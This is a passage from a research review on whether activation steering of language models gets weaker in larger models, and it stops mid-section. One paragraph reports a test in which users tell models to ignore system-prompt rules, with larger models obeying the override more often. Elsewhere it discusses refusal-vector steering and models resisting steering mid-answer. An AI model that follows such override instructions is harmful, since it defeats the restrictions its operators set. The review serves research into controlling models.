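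The average effect is also small, a rise of 0.037 in the target's probability, although some concepts in other models showed much larger effects. The Europe and Asia vector, for example, raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. These targets were also all single tokens. Refusal is not a single token, so for his one refusal test, on a 1B Llama model, Billa had to replace $A_{\text{lin}}$ with a measure of how well the vector separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Nobody has shown that alignment with the output predicts how well refusal or sycophancy can be steered in a large chat model.

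### Newer and larger models

A team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan made a much broader claim in a study published in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* quotes the study's statement that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The team tested 512 concepts on open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, but could not test closed models such as Claude.

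The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and lovers of particular places. These are closer to what people want from steering than single-token answers are. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reused the concepts and the basic procedure. They took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked for the model's thoughts on each. Half the prompts also began with an instruction to play someone who fits the concept, such as a person afraid of marriage. They recorded the activation at a token near the end of each prompt and trained a predictor to distinguish prompts with the instruction from those without it.

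The predictor, called a recursive feature machine, isn't linear, so it has no single set of weights to use as a steering vector. Instead, the method looks at the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$, the direction in which the prediction $f$ rises fastest from each activation $h_i$, and combines the gradients in a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive across all examples. With a linear predictor, every gradient would be the same and the method would return the ordinary probe weights. The *Science* paper added such a vector at nearly every layer. According to UC San Diego, finding and steering a concept took under a minute on one GPU.

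"Newer and larger" combines two changes, and the comparison also depends on details unrelated to either. Davarmanesh and colleagues show how much such details matter by keeping the model fixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, they changed only the token from which they read the activation, choosing among the few formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's reply.

| Concept class | Marker that opens the reply's header | Marker that closes it | Token chosen separately at each layer |
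|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The earlier study used the closing marker, and with it about half the concepts counted as steerable, but almost none of the fears did. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead picked, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the role-playing instruction, which raised the average to 78.2%. They then trained the predictor on the amount of attention in each prompt instead of a yes-or-no label, reasoning that the instruction affects some prompts far more than others. With the full method, about 95% of the concepts counted as steerable.

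Changing only the recipe can therefore raise the share of concepts that can be steered in an 8B model from half to nearly all. If an 8B and a 70B model differ under one fixed recipe, the recipe might simply suit the larger model better. With the better recipe, a larger model could beat the 8B model by at most about five points on this benchmark. Davarmanesh and colleagues report that their method also helped in models of up to 70 billion parameters, so there is no sign that large models are harder to steer this way.

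The models did differ in which layers needed steering. The 8B model did best with the vector added at every available layer, and the signs of the concept were strongest in layers 5 to 20. Llama 3.3 70B did best with the vector added at around 70 layers, though using about half the layers worked nearly as well. Its concept-related layers were mostly among the earlier layers, while those in the 14B and 32B Qwen models were among the later ones.

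A newer model can be harder to steer. *Do No Harm* used an interface from the company Goodfire to strengthen or weaken the ten most relevant sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents for concepts such as fairness and empathy. SAE latents are directions that a separate network learns when it splits activations into sparse, often interpretable parts. Llama 3.3 was significantly more resistant to steering on moral questions than Llama 3.1, and more confident in its answers. Both versions were steered at nominal strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, so this might be another case where a fixed strength pushes one model less than the other.

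### Steering against prompting

A user who wants a model to write about apple trees can simply ask it to. If larger models follow such requests better, steering could work as well on them as on smaller models and still be less worth using. The standard comparison is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Prompting beat every steering method they tried, and fine-tuning came second.

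In an AxBench test, the model must answer an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept. A second language model scores the answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, as in the OLMo 2 study. AxBench uses five instructions to pick the best steering strength and five others to score it. Choosing the strength this way removes the worst problem with comparing raw strengths across model sizes.

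*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* extended the comparison to Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters and introduced a training method called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction, a normal answer and an answer that includes the concept. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the normal one, while removing its direction from the activations makes the normal answer more likely. An older method, BiPO, had a similar two-way design but tied the steered model's probabilities to the original model's. RePS drops that tie because steering is often meant to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming.

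The table shows scores for prompting, a single vector trained with RePS, and plain difference of means, which AxBench had tested on the two smaller models.

| Model | Layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.297 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.158 |
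| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | – |

The RePS team concludes that these vectors scale with model size. The scores rise with size if one takes the better layer of each model, but the largest increase, from 0.892 to 1.230, comes with the switch to Gemma 3, when almost everything else in the experiment also changed. The Gemma 3 models are from a newer generation, could write answers six times as long, and were tested on a smaller set of 100 concepts with improved data. Each method also got more than twice as many tuning runs. The scores for prompting jumped at the same point, which suggests that the new test was easier or the new generation was better.

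Scores varied less within each generation. From 12B to 27B, the RePS vector gained 0.039 points and prompting gained 0.061. From 2B to 9B, the RePS vector gained 0.136 at the better layer, and only 0.018 at the later one. The difference-of-means score barely changed, rising slightly at the earlier layer and falling slightly at the later one. Even these comparisons are loose, because each Gemma 2 layer had its own list of 500 concepts. Still, a decline as steep as the one in Llama 2 should have been visible, and the scores show no such decline.

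Prompting, however, improved a great deal as models got better at following instructions, and it improved faster than steering did. The best RePS vector beat prompting at 2B parameters but reached only 82 to 83% of the prompting score at 9B, 12B and 27B.

The RePS team also trained two more elaborate interventions. Their best scores were slightly higher than the single vector's at 2B and lower in every larger model. LoReFT, which applies a small learned transformation to the activations instead of adding a fixed vector, scored about 0.8 at 2B, 0.76 at 9B, 0.65 at 12B and 0.44 at 27B. LoRA, which learns small changes to the model's weights, dropped from 0.80 at 2B to 0.63 at 9B but reached 0.95 and 0.98 in the two Gemma 3 models (12B and 27B). The RePS team thinks a longer search for good training settings might improve both methods. A researcher who had tested only LoReFT would have concluded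 that steering gets much worse in larger models, although tests of single vectors alone would have suggested the opposite.

Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when the user tries to override the restrictions. The RePS paper tested 20 rules about what not to write, applied either through a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) or by steering with a vector in reverse. The user then told the model to ignore its instructions. The system prompt's score fell from 0.774 at 2B to 0.561, 0.427 and then 0.275 at 27B, because models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's instructions better. The RePS vector, at its better layer, scored 0.808, 0.952, 0.870 and 0.734. Its lead over the system prompt therefore grew from 0.03 at 2B to 0.46 at 27B, but its own score peaked at 9B, so these results don't show that larger models are more steerable.

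Prompting has also been hard to beat in tests without an attacker. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared it with Goodfire's automatic steering on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten goals with 30 prompts each, and judged prompting the cheapest and most reliable control. Google DeepMind researchers trained steering vectors for two versions of Gemini 1.5. The vectors raised the first version's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by over 10%, but did not beat the stronger prompting baselines on the second version.

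The RePS paper cites the Gemini work as evidence that BiPO struggles in production-sized models. BiPO also scores poorly in the RePS paper's own tests, but about as poorly at 2B (0.199 and 0.173) as at 9B (0.217 and 0.179). The two Gemini results come from different model versions, so they don't isolate the effect of size. A newer version may start from better answers or respond better to prompts, and either would leave less for a steering vector to add.

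### Where the two views collide

These results and the Llama 2 decline mostly come from tests of different things. Ali and colleagues measured how far a refusal vector of fixed length, added at a single layer, shifted chat models' multiple-choice answers. Billa used base models and single-word facts, the *Science* study used personas and moods with a vector at almost every layer, and AxBench uses the best strength for each concept. A refusal vector of fixed strength could therefore become less effective in larger Llama 2 models without contradicting any of these results. The two tests of plain difference-of-means vectors, the methods here most similar to CAA, also stop at 6.9 and 9 billion parameters, while most of the drop in Llama 2 came between 7 and 13 billion.

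The RePS results conflict with the Gemma 3 experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, where the larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer. RePS vectors steered Gemma 3 12B and 27B to average scores above 1.2 out of 2 on a scale that gives incoherent text zero. So for many concepts there is a usable steering strength at 27 billion parameters, at least with a trained vector. The forum post's pessimism may still be right for overriding a fact the model gives with high confidence, because a model can mention apple trees without saying anything false.

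The evidence for the stronger claim, that larger models are easier to steer, is weaker than the claim's wording in *Science* suggests. The Pythia effect is flat from 410 million parameters up, the Gemma gains within a generation are small, and the 512-concept benchmark's result for an 8B model changes with the choice of one token. "At least as well" fairly describes the Gemma results with trained vectors, but not the OLMo 2 results, where the 7B model beat the 32B one in half of the comparisons.

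## The case that concept, data and model family matter more than size

Most studies in the last two sections report one average effect per behaviour and model, which can hide anti-steerable inputs. Comparing averages over many behaviours also can't show whether the same behaviours are hard to steer in every model. The case for the third view comes mainly from studies that examined these two issues, although few of them compared different sizes of the same model.

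### Variation between inputs

Tan and colleagues ran CAA on 40 datasets. Most of these consisted of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written about a single behaviour or opinion. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and the remaining half for testing. They fitted a slope to each test input and another to the average.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. They formed a single cluster where steering worked well, as with willingness to accept a harmless change of goals, but often formed two where it worked badly, and in some datasets one of those clusters was below zero. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain the poor results, because nearly all the worst datasets had the same best layer as the others. The overall pattern stayed the same when Tan and colleagues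 changed the range of steering strengths.

The multiple-choice format partly explains this. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the propensity for the behaviour by 1, but also favours the letter B over A by 1.5, regardless of the answers' content. The slope is then 2.5 for inputs where answer B shows the behaviour and −0.5 for inputs where answer A does. If the two kinds of input are equally common, half the inputs are anti-steerable even though the average slope is 1.

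Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind in many datasets and called them steerability biases. The preferred letter differed between datasets, but where the answers were yes or no, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". Balancing the training data so that each letter and word appeared equally often didn't remove the biases. The usual corrections for a model's preference for one letter don't help either, because they change the starting propensity but not the slope. The letter and the word explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

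### A ranking that two models share

Tan and colleagues compared how steerable each dataset was in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, so behaviours that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy to steer in the other. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model.

The correlation between the two models was lower, at 0.59, when the prompt was changed. In these tests, vectors from neutral prompts were applied after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as one telling the model that humans were watching it. Squaring the correlations shows that one model's ranking accounts for 59% of the variation in the other's with the original prompts but only 34% with the changed ones, so "mostly" is a fair description only for the original prompts. The variance between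 inputs was less consistent still, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.49.

Steering also weakened on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Dataset rankings before and after the change correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors from Qwen, the larger model, therefore carried over less well, but this compares only two unrelated models, so the difference may not be due to size.

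The main finding also rests on just these two models. An appendix adds Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B and reports high correlations for every pair of models. This extends the range from 2 to 70 billion parameters, but each of the four models belongs to a different model line. (A chart in the same appendix refers to Llama 2 70B instead, which would be a proper partner for the 7B model, but the paper doesn't compare the strength of steering in the two.)

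A rank correlation also can't show whether larger models are harder to steer overall, because it depends only on the order of the behaviours. Suppose five behaviours have slopes of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.2 in a small model, and a third of those values in a large one. The rank correlation is 1, although steering is a third as strong in the large model. The horizontally stretched curve for Llama 3 70B would produce a reduction of about this size at low strengths. The correlations in Tan and colleagues therefore show only that the same behaviours tend to be easy to steer in different models.

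### Seven ways of asking the same questions

A "dataset effect" could mean that some behaviours are hard to steer, or that some datasets are badly made. Tan and colleagues had only one dataset per behaviour, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. They suggest that the datasets on which steering failed may be too small or of low quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that the model may represent several behaviours where people see one.

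Braun and colleagues tested part of this by changing the prompts while keeping the questions the same. For 36 datasets of the same kind, they built vectors from seven types of prompt, each using one or more of three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. CAA normally uses only the filled-in letter. They built each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others in a single plain format.

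All seven prompt types moved the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% in the best to 50% in the worst. In the six least steerable datasets, some prompt types had a negative average effect.

Vectors for the same behaviour differed more in direction than in their steering results. The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular vectors could therefore steer about equally well, and a behaviour that responded poorly to one vector tended to respond poorly to the others.

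This makes a badly worded prompt an unlikely cause of the dataset effect. Too little data is also unlikely, at least for datasets of this size, because vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 questions were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.99, while those built from 5 to 30 questions varied a great deal. The behaviour and the particular questions about it are still possible causes, but the experiment can't separate them because all seven prompt types used the same questions.

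### Agreement and separation

If some datasets steer badly in every model, recognising them before steering would help. Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict both the size of the steering effect and the share of anti-steerable inputs.

The first is directional agreement. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour for question $i$, and let $v$ be their average, the steering vector. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between $v$ and the differences:

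$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Here are two sets of three questions in a stream two numbers wide. Every difference has a length of 5.

| | Differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | (4, 3), (3, 4), (5, 0) | (4, 2.33) | 0.99, 0.92, 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Low agreement | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−4, 3) | (1.33, 1) | 1.00, 0.28, −0.28 | 0.33 |

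In the first set, the vector moves every question's activation in roughly the direction given by that question's own pair. In the second set, it matches the first question's direction perfectly, barely matches the second's, and moves the third question's activation the wrong way.

The example also shows a possible flaw in using agreement to predict the strength of steering. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so the second vector has a length of only 1.7, compared with 4.6 for the first. At the same multiplier, it changes the activations by about a third as much. Braun and colleagues mostly used a multiplier of 1, so vector length may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. But it is a poor explanation for the anti-steerable inputs. Shortening a vector weakens its effect but shouldn't reverse it, and datasets with high agreement had fewer reversals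 as well as larger effects.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto the line through the two group averages and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on the line and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, then $d'$ is 4. With normal distributions, a threshold at the midpoint would misclassify only 2% of activations. If the standard deviations are 4, then $d'$ is 1 and the same threshold would misclassify 31%. The most steerable datasets had two tight, separate clusters, while the least steerable had two wide ones that overlapped.

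Braun (2025) gives a longer account of this work in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that CAA fails on some behaviours because it adds the same vector to every input, while the model often doesn't represent the behaviour along a straight line. This is plausible, but the thesis studies the same Llama 2 7B model and 36 datasets, so it can't show whether a single vector can capture more or fewer behaviours in larger models.

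### The same predictors in six models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) is the best test of these predictors in other models. It covers 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 about personas, 7 about safety and 5 about truth) and six models: Qwen 3 4B and 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, Bhattarai and Alhanai built a CAA vector for every dataset at a range of layers and measured its average steerability.

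They then correlated steerability with four measures of the training activations. One is the directional agreement defined above. Another is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. Unlike $d'$, it counts the spread in every direction. Of the other two, manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences really occupy.

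SNR and agreement predicted steerability best, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.81 across the six models. Manifold capacity had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66, and intrinsic dimension was nearly useless. Bhattarai and Alhanai name SNR as the best predictor, although agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models.

Differences between layers could produce such a correlation by themselves if, for instance, the middle layers had both better separation and stronger steering for every behaviour. To control for this, Bhattarai and Alhanai used a regression that in effect subtracts each layer's average from both quantities, then correlated what was left. The rank correlation for SNR, pooled over all models, was still 0.72. This result matters most for the third view because it shows that steering works better on datasets with better separation, even at the same layer. When they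 subtracted each dataset's average instead, the correlation was 0.56, so separation also helps predict which layer works best for a given behaviour. They didn't apply both controls at once.

Vector length confounds SNR as it does agreement, because a longer vector raises both the ratio and the slope. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the persona datasets by testing the ratio's numerator and denominator separately. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part alone in five of the six models, all but Qwen 3 4B.

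The study has two model sizes in each family, so it can also show whether the predictor depends on size. The table gives the rank correlation between SNR and steerability.

| Model | All 38 datasets | Persona | Safety | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
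| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

When all the datasets are pooled, the correlation is lower in the larger model of every pair. On the persona datasets alone, it is higher in the larger model of every pair, and on the other two types the direction varies. Whether SNR appears to become a better or worse predictor as models grow therefore depends on which datasets are included. Billa's output-alignment predictor did better in the larger Pythia models, but he tested it on a single set of concept pairs, so that trend may also change with different data.

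The reason separation predicts steering is less certain. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known "true" direction plus varying amounts of interference from other directions, and computed CAA vectors from them. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of interfering directions. Good separation may therefore indicate that averaging has found the right direction. But the simulation was built around a right direction, and a behaviour that steers badly may not have one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their results are correlations and don't show that better separation causes better steering.

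### Other steering methods across model families

All the evidence so far concerns CAA. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, obtained with the logit lens. Instead of adding a vector, it favours the tokens whose probability rose the most between the two layers. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. The paper that introduced DoLa tested it only on the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models, using two tests of factual accuracy, TruthfulQA and FACTOR.

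Among the seven models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, DoLa raised the share of correct TruthfulQA answers by 6 percentage points in the original Llama and by 3 in Pythia. It made no difference in four of the others and lowered the share by 2 points in Qwen 2. In most models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same late layer, so the comparison with an earlier layer helped little.

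Three families also had a version with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy with DoLa, in percentage points. TruthfulQA has two columns because the paper's main results and its appendix give different baselines.

| Model | TruthfulQA (main results) | TruthfulQA (appendix) | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | −3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
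| Llama 3 8B | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | −2 | +1.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | −5 | −5.0 | +0.2 |

In the main results for DoLa, the gap between two sizes of one family is at most 3 points, while the gap between families at about 7B is 8 points, which supports the third view. In the appendix, however, the larger model does worse on TruthfulQA in all three families, and the gap within Qwen 2 is nearly 7 points, about as large as the gap between families. Results on FACTOR show no consistent trend. Family probably matters more than size for DoLa, but the results are too inconsistent to settle the question.

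The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model will usually continue with antonyms. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A function vector is the sum of selected heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream of a prompt without them. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples and substituted into one without. Da Silva and colleagues measured how often each method restored at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give, using 11 tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation.

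With standard settings, function vectors reached that level in 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the layer, strength and number of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached that level in 35%. The right settings could differ widely between models of similar size. For capital cities, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, needed 2 of its 448 heads, while Mistral 7B showed no effect until the vector included 128 heads. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers, the width, the type of attention or other features of the architecture explained the differences, and found no clear pattern.

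Da Silva and colleagues did notice that task vectors were more stable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But all seven were Llama or Qwen models. Task vectors weren't tested on any Gemma 2 model, so the results leave out the large model most likely to have been an exception, Gemma 2 27B, in which function vectors worked especially badly.

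### How a dataset effect and a size effect can coexist

Suppose the steerability of behaviour $b$ in model $m$ is simply a product:

$$s_{b,m} = a_m\,c_b$$

where $c_b$ depends on the behaviour and $a_m$ falls as models grow. Every model then ranks the behaviours identically, as the strongest version of the third view would predict, and steering still weakens with size. To show that size matters less, a study has to compare how much steerability varies between behaviours with how much it varies between sizes of one family.

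The evidence on how steering varies with behaviour is much better than the evidence on how it varies with size. Within a single 7B model, the anti-steerable share ranges from 3 to 50% across behaviours, and there is no comparable range for size. However, the OLMo 2 study shows that size can still have an effect when the behaviours are the same, with the smaller model doing better more often.

The effect of size on reliability also depends on whether size changes the average slope or the spread around it. Suppose the slopes in a small model follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of inputs are then anti-steerable, close to what Braun and colleagues found. If every slope is half as large in a bigger model, the share is still 31%, and the user can compensate by doubling the steering strength. If the mean halves but the spread stays the same, the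 share rises to 40%, and increasing the strength won't reduce it. If the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.5, only 16% of inputs are anti-steerable, so steering is weaker but more reliable. Real slopes can have two clusters, so the exact percentages would differ.

Averages alone can't distinguish these cases, and few studies report the spread across inputs at each model size. Tan and colleagues measured this spread, but in models from different families. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared pairs of models from the same family, but they analysed the average slope for each dataset. Fitting a slope to every input in their six models, with the same datasets, would show whether the share of anti-steerable inputs changes with size, up to 14 billion parameters.

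## Whether larger models notice and correct steering

Steering can also fail partway through an answer, if the model corrects itself and returns to the question. Tests that score a single answer letter miss this because the answer ends before the model can recover. If larger models recover more often, steering could become less reliable with size even if the vector initially works just as well. The forum post that found a narrowing usable range in Gemma 3 cites Llama 3.3 70B as an example of a model that recovers.

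### Recovery in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such recoveries in five models. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with an SAE latent for body positions. The model started to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. McKenzie and colleagues call recovery from irrelevant steering during text generation endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

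McKenzie and colleagues used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. Without steering, all five models averaged between 88 and 92 points out of 100. For each question, they picked a random latent, excluding those most active in a normal answer and those with abstract labels, and added its direction at one layer for every generated token. They set each latent's strength separately to aim for an average score of 30 on the first attempt, so steering did roughly equal damage in every model.

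Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the answers. It split each answer into attempts, with a new one beginning wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. An answer counted as a recovery if it had at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first.

| Model | Steered layer | Relative depth | Layers remaining | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
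| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41.3% | 47 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59.4% | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 47.8% | 24 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 61.9% | 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 61.5% | 10 | under 1% |

Each rate comes from 4,500 to 5,000 answers, so the 70B model's lead is unlikely to be chance. That model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, while the other models restarted in at most 1.2%. Four other judge models also gave the 70B model the highest rate. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles also produced recoveries, in 3.6% of 278 answers, so the result doesn't depend on SAE latents.

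Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetition. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every latent, the restart rate peaked at only 2.7%, so an experiment with one fixed strength could easily miss most of the effect.

A self-monitoring instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction. The instruction had a greater effect in larger models, but this could be because they follow instructions better. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that the prompt may just encourage phrases like "wait, that's not right" without activating any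 existing monitoring process.

### Noticing the error and resisting the push

None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart, so steering causes the restarts. The model might restart because it detects something wrong in its activations, or because it detects from its own text that it isn't answering the question.

To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that the 70B model had written under steering. They gave this text to the same model without steering, as the start of its own answer, and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. The steered model's rate is lower than its usual 7.4% because the selection left out answers with an early restart. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer,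 compared with about 50% under steering.

So the model can notice the error just by reading it. Steering seems to make the model less likely to notice the error, and it makes the correction less successful.

Staying on topic after recovering is a separate problem, because the steering vector is still pushing the model away from the question. The text the model has just written helps somewhat, since a language model tends to continue with similar text. McKenzie and colleagues measured this on 447 recovery episodes, comparing three kinds of steered text.

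| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic prefix written without steering | 30.4 |
| Text after a natural correction | 54.5 |

The prefix, which was as long as the text after the correction, raised the score by about 22 points. The natural correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the vector, or from the wording of the correction, which may keep the model on topic better than ordinary text does. Selection may also contribute, because an answer counts as a recovery only if its last attempt scored better than its first, and the continuations of the prefix were not filtered this way.

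The best evidence for an internal contribution comes from removing latents. McKenzie and colleagues compared the 70B model's activations on matched questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and found 26 latents that differed. Setting these latents to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, a 25% reduction, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Removing random latents with similar activity produced no reduction.

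Three quarters of the restarts remained after the 26 latents were removed, though, and these latents don't look like a dedicated detector of off-topic text. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. A repeat on 20 new questions also found fewer recoveries after removal, but the counts were small, with 7 to 9 recoveries instead of 12 in about 240 answers per condition.

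### Whether model size explains the difference

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Their results make size alone an unlikely explanation, because Gemma 2 27B recovered in fewer than 1% of answers, as did models a third and a tenth of its size. If recovery becomes common in Gemma 2 at some size, that size is above 27 billion parameters, and the study included no larger Gemma model.

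The evidence for an effect of size therefore depends on comparing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different releases and were steered at different relative depths. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at a depth of 41%, leaving 47 layers after that point, and the 8B model at 59%, leaving 13. The latents for the 70B model came from layer 50, and steering there, at a depth of 62.5%, would have closely matched the 8B model. The researchers steered at layer 33 instead because the recoveries were clearer there, and they suggest that earlier steering leaves more computation to correct it. They acknowledge that choosing the layer this way could introduce bias.

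Depth can't be the whole explanation either. Gemma 2 27B was tested at depths of 48% and 74%, and its recovery rate was below 1% even at the depth that produced more recoveries. Steering the 8B model at several depths would show how much of the gap between the two Llama models comes from the choice of layer.

Restarting is also easy to train. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often as the share of such examples grew, but its restarts were no more successful than before. A difference in restart rates between two models could therefore reflect differences in their training data. Running the unsteered test on the smaller models would show whether they rarely correct off-topic text even without steering.

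The measure also misses silent recovery, in which the model drifts back to the question without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for gradual improvement, but didn't use its scores because people who checked them gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to answers the judge had rated 8 or higher. The calibration could also hide silent correction. If a model's later layers cancel part of the vector, the experimenter has to steer harder to bring the first attempt down to 30 points, and the model then looks no more resistant than any other.

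McKenzie and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that refusal steering is weaker in larger Llama 2 models. Explicit recovery is unlikely to have caused that decline, because the Llama 2 test left no room for a restart, and a recovery rate of 3.8% would barely lower the average effect anyway. Silent correction inside the network is a more plausible link between the two results.

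### Earlier work on self-repair

Researchers had already found silent correction when they removed parts of a model instead of adding a vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer.

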